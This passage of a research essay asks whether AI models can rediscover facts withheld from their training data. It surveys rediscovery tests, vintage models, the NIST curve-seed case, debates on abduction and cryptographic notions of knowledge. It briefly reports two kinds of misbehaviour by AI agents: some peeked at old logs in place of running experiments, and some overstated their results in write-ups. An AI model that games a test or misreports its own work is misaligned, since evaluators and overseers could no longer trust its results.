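In its simplest form, the proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, like the 1,024 answers above. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this leaves out people who eat the same lunch every day, because their habits are "too systematic". Most people's lunches are partly predictable. Someone who knows that a colleague often has tuna can guess Tuesday's lunch better than chance but may still be wrong.

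### Plausible facts

Science has many facts of this intermediate kind. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model could hardly ever discover anything. It would have no reason to prefer an unseen truth to any of the far more numerous unseen falsehoods. In November 2026 they proposed a version that in effect sorts unseen statements into three groups:

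- settled statements, which the training data make almost certain;
- plausible statements, whose probability of being true lies between two values, α and β;
- arbitrary statements, which the data give no reason to prefer to countless false ones.

Suppose a model proposes 100 plausible statements, each with a 20% chance of being true. On average, 20 will be discoveries and 80 will be errors, a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or one to four. If γ is the average probability for the statements that the model proposes, the expected ratio of discoveries to errors is γ/(1 − γ). Since γ must lie between α and β,

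α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries/errors ≤ β/(1 − β)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.6, for example, the model will make between one discovery for every nine errors and three discoveries for every two errors. It can improve the ratio by proposing only its safest candidates, but those are also the least surprising.

The theory also predicts that a model will discover more if more of its training examples are one of a kind. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this on the Materials Project, a public database of mostly calculated properties of materials. They trained models on entries from November 2024 and tested them on formulas that first appeared in the database by September 2025. Each model received a list of chemical elements, some properties of the material and the positions of its atoms, without being told which atom was which. It had 16 tries to give the exact formula.

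OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b succeeded for 21.3% of the materials when every combination of elements in its training examples appeared more than once, and for 27.8% when each combination appeared only once. The number of examples was the same in both cases. A Gemma model showed the same trend, and so did both models on a task about DNA sequences.

Much of the success depended on the information about each material in the prompt. The success rate fell from 27.8% to 20.6% without the positions of the atoms, and to 13.9% with only the list of elements. It rose to 97.3% when the prompt included a full explanation written by a model that had seen the answer. The experiment does not test the formula for discoveries and errors, because α and β are hard to estimate. It may also undercount discoveries, since a material with the right properties but a different formula counted as a failure.

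Such a formula would be hard to label simply as derivable or not derivable. Suppose a model reduces 1,024 equally likely candidates to a list of 16 that contains the right one. It has supplied six of the ten bits needed to identify the right candidate. A chemist who can test the candidates will find the right one after at most 15 tests, or after four if each test can rule out half the remaining candidates. Someone who can't test anything has a one-in-16 chance of picking it. Whether the formula counts as derivable therefore depends on how many tries the model gets and on what its user can measure.

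### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI model worked out a historical accident that had seemed lost for good. Many digital signatures rely on equations called elliptic curves. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted several curves generated from published "seeds", numbers that looked random. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency had supplied these seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the National Security Agency had chosen seeds that produced curves it could break.

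The best clue came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. He remembered starting with a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and scrambling it with a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number. In 2023, Valsorda offered a prize in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* to anyone who could find the original sentences. People hashed many candidates, but none matched.

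Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, describes the main steps:

1. Claude guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s.
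2. It noticed that in some seeds every 32-bit block began with a zero. The probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 5,810, but one common generator always produces such numbers.
3. That generator calculates each number from the one before by a simple formula, so Claude could run it backwards to its starting value.
4. The starting values turned out to be clock readings from 1997 and 1998.

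The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The seed was the 1,842nd candidate the program tried. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the method by writing a separate program that follows it.

The seed is 160 bits long, but someone who knew the method would have far fewer unknown bits to find. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶ possible starting times. Valsorda adds four bits for a choice among the first 16 usable curves from each starting time, and concludes that the agency had "barely 30 bits of freedom". A known proposal for secretly choosing a weak curve would have needed about 70 bits.

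The second at which somebody started a program in 1997 is a particular fact, like a museum's catalogue number, that no law of nature implies. The person best placed to know it remembered something else. A reasoner could still derive it by checking guesses against the published seeds. If every second in those two years could lead to 10,000 candidates, there would be about 2³⁹ in all. The probability that at least one wrong candidate would match a given 160-bit seed by chance is about 2³⁹/2¹⁶⁰, or less than one in 10³⁶.

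Particular facts can therefore sometimes be derived. If the museum published a hash of the teapot's six-digit number, a laptop could find the number in about a second by hashing all one million possibilities. A developer who wants to hide a particular fact has to remove both the fact and any record detailed enough to confirm a guess.

About half of the usable seeds that the program produced never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no good explanation. Four seeds for another family of curves seemed at first to date from February 1984. Doubling the clock reading gives 17 April 1998, which fits much better, so the program may have halved the clock reading, but nobody has confirmed this.

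### Experimental access

The seeds needed no new measurements because the relevant data were already public. Published data are the lowest level of experimental access, and they can settle questions that people have not yet thought to use them for.

The next level is a simulator, which computes the consequences of its premises without observing anything. It can replace an experiment only if the premises settle the answer and the program represents them accurately. Adjustments that worked well in GraphCast worked much less well in another weather model, which shows how misleading a single simulator can be.

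A model can also propose measurements for people to make. In May 2025 Ali Ghareeb, Benjamin Chang and their colleagues at the non-profit lab FutureHouse described Robin, a system of language-model agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed drugs to test on cultured eye cells and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. It identified ripasudil, an existing eye drug that, as far as the group knew, nobody had proposed for this disease. The project took about two and a half months from idea to paper. The experiments showed an effect in cells, but showing that the drug helps patients would take much more testing.

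An automated laboratory lets a model run many more tests. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a harmless test protein, and robots prepared and measured them. The experiment tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. The cost of making the protein fell 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. People still prepared and loaded the supplies, and the result covers only one protein.

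Robots can collect results faster than anyone can interpret them correctly. In 2023 a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that in 17 days its automated A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. A few months later Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that in many cases the automatic analysis had misidentified a known compound as the intended new one.

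### Can intelligence replace experiments?

A reasoner with a better theory of the reaction might have needed to test only a few dozen mixtures instead of 36,000. People disagree about how much better theories could reduce the number of experiments needed.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that human scientists use only a small part of the information in their data. He wrote that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as one possible explanation. In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that thinking alone can't cure a disease or show how cells age, because researchers have to do experiments on living things, and these take time however clever the researchers are.

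In 2023 a physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the falling apple in detail and argued that much simpler rules would explain the frames equally well. A rough calculation supports this. Over a fall of one metre, relativity changes Newton's prediction by about one part in 10¹⁶, a distance smaller than the width of a proton, which no webcam could detect. But Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would consider relativity, not that it would prefer it. A reasoner can think of a theory with very little data, but it needs evidence to choose that theory over its rivals.

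Einstein's work gives some support to both sides. He developed general relativity mostly by reasoning, and in 1915 he used it to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. The old data therefore contained information that nobody had been able to use. But astronomers had found the drift only through many decades of careful observation, and they had to photograph stars during an eclipse in 1919 to test the theory's prediction that the Sun bends starlight.

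Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that slow experiments, scarce data and chaos limit what intelligence can achieve. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. But he expected powerful AI to pick better experiments and invent better instruments, and so to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. His forecast assumes that much of the delay in biology comes from poor choices of experiment and not from waiting for cells to grow.

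In terms of the 1,024 answers, Yudkowsky believes that scientists make something like 512 measurements where ten would do, while Kelly emphasises how long each of the ten would take. Neither essay measures how wasteful ordinary science is. The amount of waste probably varies a lot between subjects, because a test may take a millisecond in software and several years in medicine. For the same reason, removing a fact that takes ten measurements to recover might delay a user by less than a second or by decades.

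## What have AI systems rediscovered when the answer was withheld?

People who disagree about how far reasoning can replace experiments can test particular cases. In a rediscovery test, researchers withhold a known result from an AI system, give it the premises it would need, and measure how much of the result it finds. The hard part is keeping the answer secret, because a language model may have read it in training and a carelessly worded question can reveal it.

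### Designing a test

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed a demanding version called the Einstein Test, meant for breakthroughs as large as special relativity. It would work as follows:

1. The developers tell a testing team how their system works and how they train it.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it, leaving out anything later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test.
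3. The testers describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without hinting at which facts later turned out to matter.
4. The system can ask human assistants for experiments. If scientists of the period made the experiment or could have made it, the assistants supply the data. If not, the system can propose another, and the assistants have someone carry it out.
5. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical theory, or better.

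The assistants matter because they let the system run experiments. In 1902, for example, Philipp Lenard found that brighter light does not knock faster electrons out of a metal. The theories of the time suggested that it should, so a system with only the physics of 1900 could not have deduced Lenard's result, but it could have asked the assistants to make the measurement. Without assistants, testers might mistake missing information for poor reasoning.

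The proposal does not specify how much time and money the system may spend or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce. It also requires training data that contains no later knowledge, which is very hard to assemble.

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, suggests making a modern model forget one result. The tester would remove a theorem or algorithm together with its "forget-closure", which consists of rewordings, supporting lemmas, and chains of facts that lead to it. The tester would then check for remnants, for example by seeing whether a little fine-tuning brings the result back. Finally, the tester would give the model permitted axioms and tools and ask it to derive the result.

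One of Yang's suggested targets is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which searches a text for a given string without going back over letters it has already read. The obvious method can take about a billion comparisons to find a string of 1,000 letters in a text of a million letters, while this algorithm needs about two million. A computer can check both the answers and the speed, so the test needs no human judge.

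Taken literally, though, Yang's forget-closure would include the permitted axioms if they imply the result, because they would be part of a chain of facts that leads to it. The tester therefore has to choose which supporting facts to remove, as in the experiments on invented families. Leaving too many gives the model only an easy last step to take, but removing too many damages the model, which makes a failure hard to interpret. Yang reports no experiments.

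Disguising the question takes less work. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite well-known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. This makes it harder for a model to recite what it has read, but a model that knows the solution may still recognise the problem.

Testers can avoid that risk by inventing problems, but answers can leak in other ways. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, describes tests in which agents must work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. When old logs or shared folders were visible, some agents tried to look at previous attempts instead of running the experiments themselves.

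Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that many claims of discovery by AI are impossible to refute, because outsiders can't search the training data, companies keep updating their models, and reports leave out the conversations in which people steered the model.

### Models that have read only old text

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several groups have trained "vintage" models of this kind.

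Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis, with 3.3 billion parameters, on text from before 1900. He wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity, as 张 (2026) recounts in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. He described physical effects to the model and gave it a thought experiment that had helped Einstein, in which a person in a closed lift accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth, and so can't tell acceleration from gravity.

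The model's most interesting answer was about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. It suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Einstein had proposed something similar in 1905, but with an equation. If light of frequency ν arrives in packets of energy hν, where h is a constant, and an electron needs energy W to escape from the metal, then the fastest electrons leave with energy

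K = hν − W

For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts (eV). A packet of blue light carries about 2.8 eV, so electrons leave with up to 0.5 eV. A packet of red light carries only about 1.8 eV, so ordinary red light frees no electrons, however bright it is. None of this follows from the model's remark, because the remark did not connect the energy of a pulse with the colour of the light. Most of the time the model failed altogether and produced plausible phrases in the style of old physics books.

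A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) name later inventions and discoveries that such a model might be able to rediscover, including Igor Sikorsky's helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They do not report that talkie has rediscovered any of them.

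They tested whether talkie could learn to program in Python, a language that appeared 60 years after its cutoff, from a few examples in the prompt. Given 100 attempts at each problem, talkie solved only those that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In its best solution, it was given a program that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and asked for one that undoes the shift. It copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus. Vintage models improved slowly at these problems as they grew, but stayed far behind models trained on the web.

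The filter missed some later text. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his time in office. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Library records sometimes misdate modern books, and old books come with new introductions and footnotes. The AI systems that transcribe old scans most accurately also tend to insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues then used two modern Claude models to help train talkie to hold conversations, which could also have introduced modern ideas.

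Poor transcription also makes the models weaker. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised their efficiency to 70%.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Talkie's weakness therefore comes partly from its size, which the twin shares. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 230 times as many parameters as talkie.

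In April 2026 talkie was the largest vintage model its makers knew of. They were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. Even that model would be far weaker than the best models of 2026. Anyone who tests rediscovery with vintage models therefore has to accept a weak reasoner, because the stronger models have probably read the answer.

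### Withholding recent findings

Researchers can test strong models on findings too new for them to have read. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported results from one such test, InnovationEval, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Models had to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 43 and 40.4. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

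Two newer models scored higher, but they had prior knowledge of the human method, so their scores reflect recall as well as invention. Even with that knowledge, they did not fully solve the task. The older models may therefore have failed partly because they could not make a good idea work, and not only because they never came up with one.

In July 2026 Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and their colleagues tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave well-resourced AI agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, one question per agent, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The papers couldn't be in a model's training data, so this is about as clean a test as possible. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The authors understand the questions better than anyone else, but may favour their own approach. Two cases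 are also too few to estimate how often agents would succeed.

The most successful recent test, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), used questions from three papers that had been among the most highly rated at a leading AI conference. Du and Chung gave their system, Station, each question and the materials for experiments, but not the findings or internet access. One paper examined whether a game-playing AI makes internal plans while solving a box-pushing puzzle. Another looked for simple structure in the outputs of a language model. The third studied how neural networks that process one input at a time remember when things happened.

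Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts before the first run. A part counted as rediscovered only if the system's final report stated something substantially similar and gave evidence for it. GPT-5.5 graded the reports, and experts who did not know which system had written them largely agreed with its grades. Du and Chung ran two other systems on the same questions with the same total experiment time. The average shares of findings that each system recovered in three runs were:

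| Withheld paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in a game-playing AI | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory for time in neural networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover three versions, each using a different language model.

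There are two reasons to be careful with Station's scores. The paper on game-playing, which Chung co-wrote, appeared in 2025, about a year before the release of GPT-5.5, so some of the models may have been trained on it. The question was also leading, because it asked both whether the AI has plans and how they guide its behaviour. But the other systems used the same models and received the same questions, and recovered very little of that paper. Memory and leading questions therefore can't explain much of the gap unless Station was better at exploiting them.

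Two further tasks had no paper to reproduce. In one, Station's agents investigated subliminal learning, in which a language model that prefers cats, for example, passes this preference to another model through training data consisting only of numbers. The agents found that the preference transferred best when the second model's training had an intermediate number of adjustable directions. Human researchers reported the same pattern after the agents' knowledge cutoffs, so the agents could not have read it. In July 2026 Lawrence Feng argued that the transfer can happen with any number of directions, given enough data and a suitable learning rate. If he is right, the researchers and the agents may both have found a pattern that depended on their settings.

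### The model and its harness

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, other agents and a working routine. Station's harness imitates a small research community. Six agents work at a time, three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. They choose their own projects, run experiments, message one another and write papers for a shared archive. An agent leaves after at most 150 rounds, and its successor can inherit its notes.

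Du and Chung added two features to stop agents from drifting towards easy questions. A supervising agent keeps the others working on the projects they proposed. Every 50 rounds, each agent must also stop and consider whether a human researcher would find its work important. One agent had been studying how the game-playing AI keeps track of walls. After such a pause, it applied the same analysis to the boxes, which move, and so got closer to the question of planning.

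Station recovered 75.8% of the findings about game-playing with these two features and 57.9% without them, or about 8.3 and 6.4 of the 11 findings. Both versions used the same models, so most of this difference must come from the harness, although three runs of each is a small sample.

The comparison with the other systems is less controlled, because Station mixes three models. AI Scientist-v2 used each of the three separately and never averaged more than 20.6%, so one very good model doesn't explain Station's success. The mixture may have helped, since different models can find different things. Even without the two extra features, Station was far ahead of the other systems on the game-playing task, but the experiment can't show how much of that lead came from the mixture rather than the shared archive or the long runs. Matching experiment time also leaves out the computation that agents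 use to think and write.

Still, a statement such as "GPT-5.5 cannot work this out" is incomplete unless it names the harness. A developer who had tested only the Codex system would have concluded that GPT-5.5 could work out almost nothing in the game-playing paper. But a group of agents that included GPT-5.5 recovered about three quarters of it. For a filter on an open-weight model, the relevant reasoner is the model in the best harness a user can find or build, and Station's code is public.

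The agents' judgement was much weaker than their technique. Du and Chung asked an author of the game-playing paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 18 of them one or two out of five because those proposals concentrated on minor details. The agents also rarely built one discovery on another. For example, they found signs of planning inside the game-playing AI but missed that it plans both forwards from the start and backwards from the goal.

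### Can language models invent axioms?

Some people think these failures have a deeper cause. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can work out the consequences of a theory but can't invent its axioms, the basic assumptions from which everything else follows. His main example is general relativity, and he relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction proposes a new rule or cause to explain something surprising.

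Zahavy argues by elimination. Einstein could not have found general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory fit almost all the existing data. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally, as Newton's theory requires, and astronomers blamed the drift in Mercury's orbit on an unseen planet. An AI that learns by reducing its errors would have had few to reduce. Einstein could not have deduced the axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein reached them by imagining what it would feel like to fall or to stand in an accelerating lift. A language model has no such experience, so Zahavy calls it "structurally incapable" of this step.

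He concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, and that it could notice that Newton's physics conflicts with the constant speed of light. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. He limits his proposed remedy, simulated worlds in which an AI can act, to the physical sciences.

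If Zahavy is right, a language model cannot reach Einstein's assumptions by further deduction, so they act like missing information. A filter that removed a theory's axioms might then give lasting protection, even if the model could derive everything else.

The rediscovery tests seem to give Zahavy less support. Machina Mirabilis failed to find general relativity even though Hla had already told it about the lift. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could do the work that remained, so this failure doesn't show whether a stronger model could have thought of the lift. Station's agents were poor at choosing important questions, which fits his view better, but they also found new patterns by running experiments in software, without any physical sensation.

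Zahavy also cites a 2025 experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and their colleagues, who trained a model on the motions of simulated planets. As Zahavy describes it, the model produced a different, wrong law for each planetary system instead of Newton's law of gravity. This is good evidence that a model can learn from orbits without discovering the law behind them, but weak evidence about systems that can also read physics, write down equations and test them.

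Several replies question whether abduction requires a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who in 1900 introduced the assumption that matter exchanges energy with light in packets of size hν, without needing to imagine any physical sensation. They say he was responding to the classical prediction that a hot object should give off infinite energy. This simplifies the history, because Planck first adjusted a formula to fit new measurements of infrared radiation and introduced the packets a few weeks later to explain why the formula worked. His discovery owed more to data than Balani and Panda allow, but it still counts against the idea that new axioms have to come from bodily experience.

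Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that language models are missing something. They think that a system will abandon a bad rule only if its errors have physical consequences for the system, and that errors have no such consequences for a model with fixed weights. They give no convincing reason why a program that discards theories that predict infinite values would not be enough.

They also report Zheng-Xin's reply that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different and largely deductive route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and assumed that a particle of a certain type carries gravity. Einstein could not have taken this route because quantum field theory did not exist in 1915. But Feynman's derivation shows that a conclusion can require a leap from one set of premises and follow by calculation from another. A model trained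 on modern physics with general relativity removed might not need Einstein's leap.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, makes the narrower claim that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. A good diagram or notation can reveal this without any physical experience. Einstein's insight may have been an example, since he identified the mass that resists a push with the mass that gravity pulls on. Farmer proposes a way to build a system that can recognise such matches, but does not claim that current models have general scientific creativity.

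*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tested one part of the leap, whether a model can give up the answer that comes most naturally. In the simplest problem, the model has to fill in the middle set in a chain of three, where the first and last sets have one element each. The natural choice is a middle set with one element. The researchers then add an operation on the middle set that must move at least one element, return every element to its place when done twice, and leave in place the element that the first set points to. The middle set may have at most three elements. It needs the fixed element and two others that swap places, so it must have exactly three.

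Fourteen models together gave the natural answer once in 13,300 attempts at problems that ruled it out. On the main set of problems, the three best models gave the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials. Without the extra conditions, they had given the natural answer in 106 of 108. These models can clearly abandon a default answer and construct another. But Shi and colleagues supplied the conditions and the form of the answer, both of which Einstein had to find himself.

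In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. According to 张, Mullainathan regards this as real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching by brute force, although it also combined ideas already in the literature. Zahavy's argument is strongest in the physical sciences, and this result is in mathematics, but the result does make it harder to maintain that language models only deduce.

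Nobody has yet given a strong model everything Einstein knew while withholding what he discovered, and nobody knows how to run that experiment cleanly. Until someone runs it, the claim that such a model could not find his axioms is a conjecture.

### Why a failure is weak evidence

A developer who wants to rely on a filter needs to know what a model can't rediscover, but rediscovery tests are much better at showing what it can. If testers have ruled out leaks, one success proves that the reasoner can derive the result from those premises with that budget. A failure can have many causes, including a poor choice of harness, as Station's results show.

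Another is too few attempts. If a system finds a result in a fraction p of its runs, the probability that it fails in all of n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 5%. Three runs will all fail about 86% of the time, so testers who stop there will probably conclude that the system can't find the result. A user who makes 100 runs has a more than 99% chance of finding it at least once. The user also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy if the answer is a program that either works or doesn't, but much harder if it is a theory.

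Graders can also be wrong. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that physics tests had marked wrong. Only 12 contained real physics errors by the model. Most of the rest had been marked wrong because of faulty questions, wrong reference answers or poor grading. After the researchers corrected the tests, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. Judging whether a report contains "substantially" the same discovery as a paper leaves more room for error than grading those questions, which had definite answers.

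Most of these tests also require one particular result. Someone who wants a practical effect can use any method that produces it, including an unpublished one. A model that fails to rediscover a removed technique may still find a substitute, but a grader who compares its answer with the original would count the substitute as a failure.

We can't assume Station would also average 62.7% in subjects where each experiment needs a laboratory, because all its tasks were about AI, where agents can run every experiment in software. People had also already chosen a promising question and prepared the materials.

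Einstein would have failed a test of whether he could derive general relativity if it had ended in 1913. Zahavy recounts that by then Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity. They published a flawed theory instead. Einstein found the mistake and completed general relativity two years later.

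## Can a filtering criterion be stated without fixing a reasoner?

A developer can easily write a filtering criterion that doesn't mention a reasoner. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document containing two or more terms from a list, and anyone can apply that rule without asking what a model could work out. But the rule doesn't show whether removing a document protects anything.

A rule that removed only the facts a model could not derive from the remaining text would avoid pointless removals, but such a rule is much harder to state without specifying the model.

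### The label depends on the reasoner

Consider a fact that the remaining text settles but does not state, such as the prime factors of 8,633. The argument that nobody can label it without choosing a reasoner is short:

1. An ideal reasoner can derive the factors, so removing them from the text hides nothing from it.
2. A reasoner that can only repeat sentences it has read can't derive them, so removing them hides them completely.
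3. Imagine a series of reasoners between these two, each able to derive everything that the one before it can. Somewhere in the series, the label changes from "underivable" to "derivable".
4. A criterion that gives the fact a single label has to put the change at some point in the series, which amounts to choosing a reasoner.

A defender can reply that a vague line may still be useful, just as people can call a basketball player tall and a toddler short without an exact definition of "tall". For 8,633, the label changes at about the level of a schoolchild, and for the 617-digit number it changes beyond the reach of any ordinary computer. A developer concerned only with reasoners between a good student and the best current models can therefore label both facts without choosing among those reasoners.

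This reply works for facts that are very easy or very hard to derive, but not for facts that some realistic reasoners can derive and others can't, such as the many findings that Station recovered and Codex missed in Du and Chung's tests.

### Facts that the remaining text leaves open

The argument assumes that the remaining text determines the fact. If it doesn't, as with the museum's catalogue number, even an ideal reasoner can't derive the fact, so the label is "underivable" for every reasoner. This is the main exception, but whether a fact is determined depends on which text remains.

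The entries on either side can give the teapot's number away, so a developer has to delete more of the catalogue. If the nearest remaining entries are 418100 and 418300, and the museum numbers its objects in order of arrival, there are 199 possibilities, and

log₂ 199 ≈ 7.6

bits are missing, compared with about 20 if the developer deletes the whole catalogue. How well the filter hides one number therefore depends on how many other numbers it removes. Users can also supply text of their own, for example by letting the model search the museum's website.

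What a reasoner can find out also depends on experimental access. A visitor can read the number on the teapot's label, so only someone who can't visit or send anyone has no way to learn it.

Developers also have to recognise that a fact is open, which means ruling out every derivation. The National Security Agency's published elliptic-curve seeds contained enough information to work out how the agency had produced them. Claude showed this in 2026, but a year earlier a developer could reasonably have thought that nothing in print revealed the method. A list of open facts therefore partly reflects what its compilers have managed to derive.

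### Knowledge in cryptography

Cryptographers have to limit what a dishonest person can learn from a message, even though they don't know who that person will be. The modern approach began with *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which noted that earlier formal models gave every participant infinite computing power, so each one knew all the consequences of the available information. The paper proposed instead that knowledge is relative to "a specific model of computation with specified computing resources".

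On their view, a message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation the receiver could not have done. A string of random digits conveys none, because the receiver could have produced one by tossing coins. Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, give the opposite example, in which Alice sends Bob the prime factors of a large number he already has. Bob gains no information in the classical sense, because the number determines its factors, but he can now do calculations he couldn't do before.

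Goldwasser and her colleagues also showed that someone can prove a claim without conveying anything else. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that 2 is not a square modulo 15, meaning that no whole number squared leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15. Bob could check this himself by trying every remainder, so imagine that the real numbers have hundreds of digits and only Alice can tell which ones are squares. They proceed as follows:

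1. Bob secretly picks a number that shares no factor with 15, say 7. He squares it to get 49, which leaves a remainder of 4.
2. He tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he sends Alice 4. If it lands tails, he doubles the 4 and sends 8.
3. Alice says whether the number she received is a square modulo 15. Since 4 is and 8 isn't, her answer tells Bob how his coin landed.
4. They repeat this 20 times, with a new number and a new toss each time.

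If 2 were a square, doubling would turn squares into other squares, and Alice could only guess how the coin had landed. Her chance of guessing right all 20 times would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Her correct answers therefore convince Bob that 2 is not a square, but he learns nothing else from them, because he already knew how his coins had landed and could have written out the whole conversation himself.

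A dishonest Bob could send a number of his own choice, such as 42, to find out whether it is a square. The full definition therefore has to cover dishonest Bobs too. Alice's side of the conversation is "zero-knowledge" if, for every efficient Bob, honest or not, an efficient program can produce conversations without her that no efficient test can distinguish from the real ones. Goldwasser and her colleagues found a more elaborate version of the procedure that meets this condition.

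This definition fixes a class of reasoners, those that work in polynomial time, without naming a particular one. In a footnote, Goldwasser and colleagues say that any other time bound would do and that they chose this one partly for simplicity. Finzi and colleagues mention cryptographic schemes designed around other bounds. In one that Ralph Merkle published in 1978, an eavesdropper needs roughly the square of the work that the honest parties do, so if they take a million steps, the eavesdropper needs about a trillion. Finzi and colleagues suggest that finer distinctions of this kind may matter for language models, such as between answering in a fixed number of steps and writing out the reasoning first.

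A developer who removed every fact that no efficient reasoner can derive would remove nothing, because for any single fact there is an efficient program that simply prints it. Cryptographers use a similar standard but avoid this problem by choosing secrets at random. Someone who writes a program before Alice draws her key can include the right key only by luck. This defence doesn't work for the boiling point of ethanol, which has always been the same for everyone.

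### What a database can't promise

Statisticians face a similar problem when they publish figures about people. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without it. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can guarantee this.

Her example is the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose someone knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database of average heights by nationality lists Lithuanian women at 66 inches, that person can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall, even if she isn't in the database.

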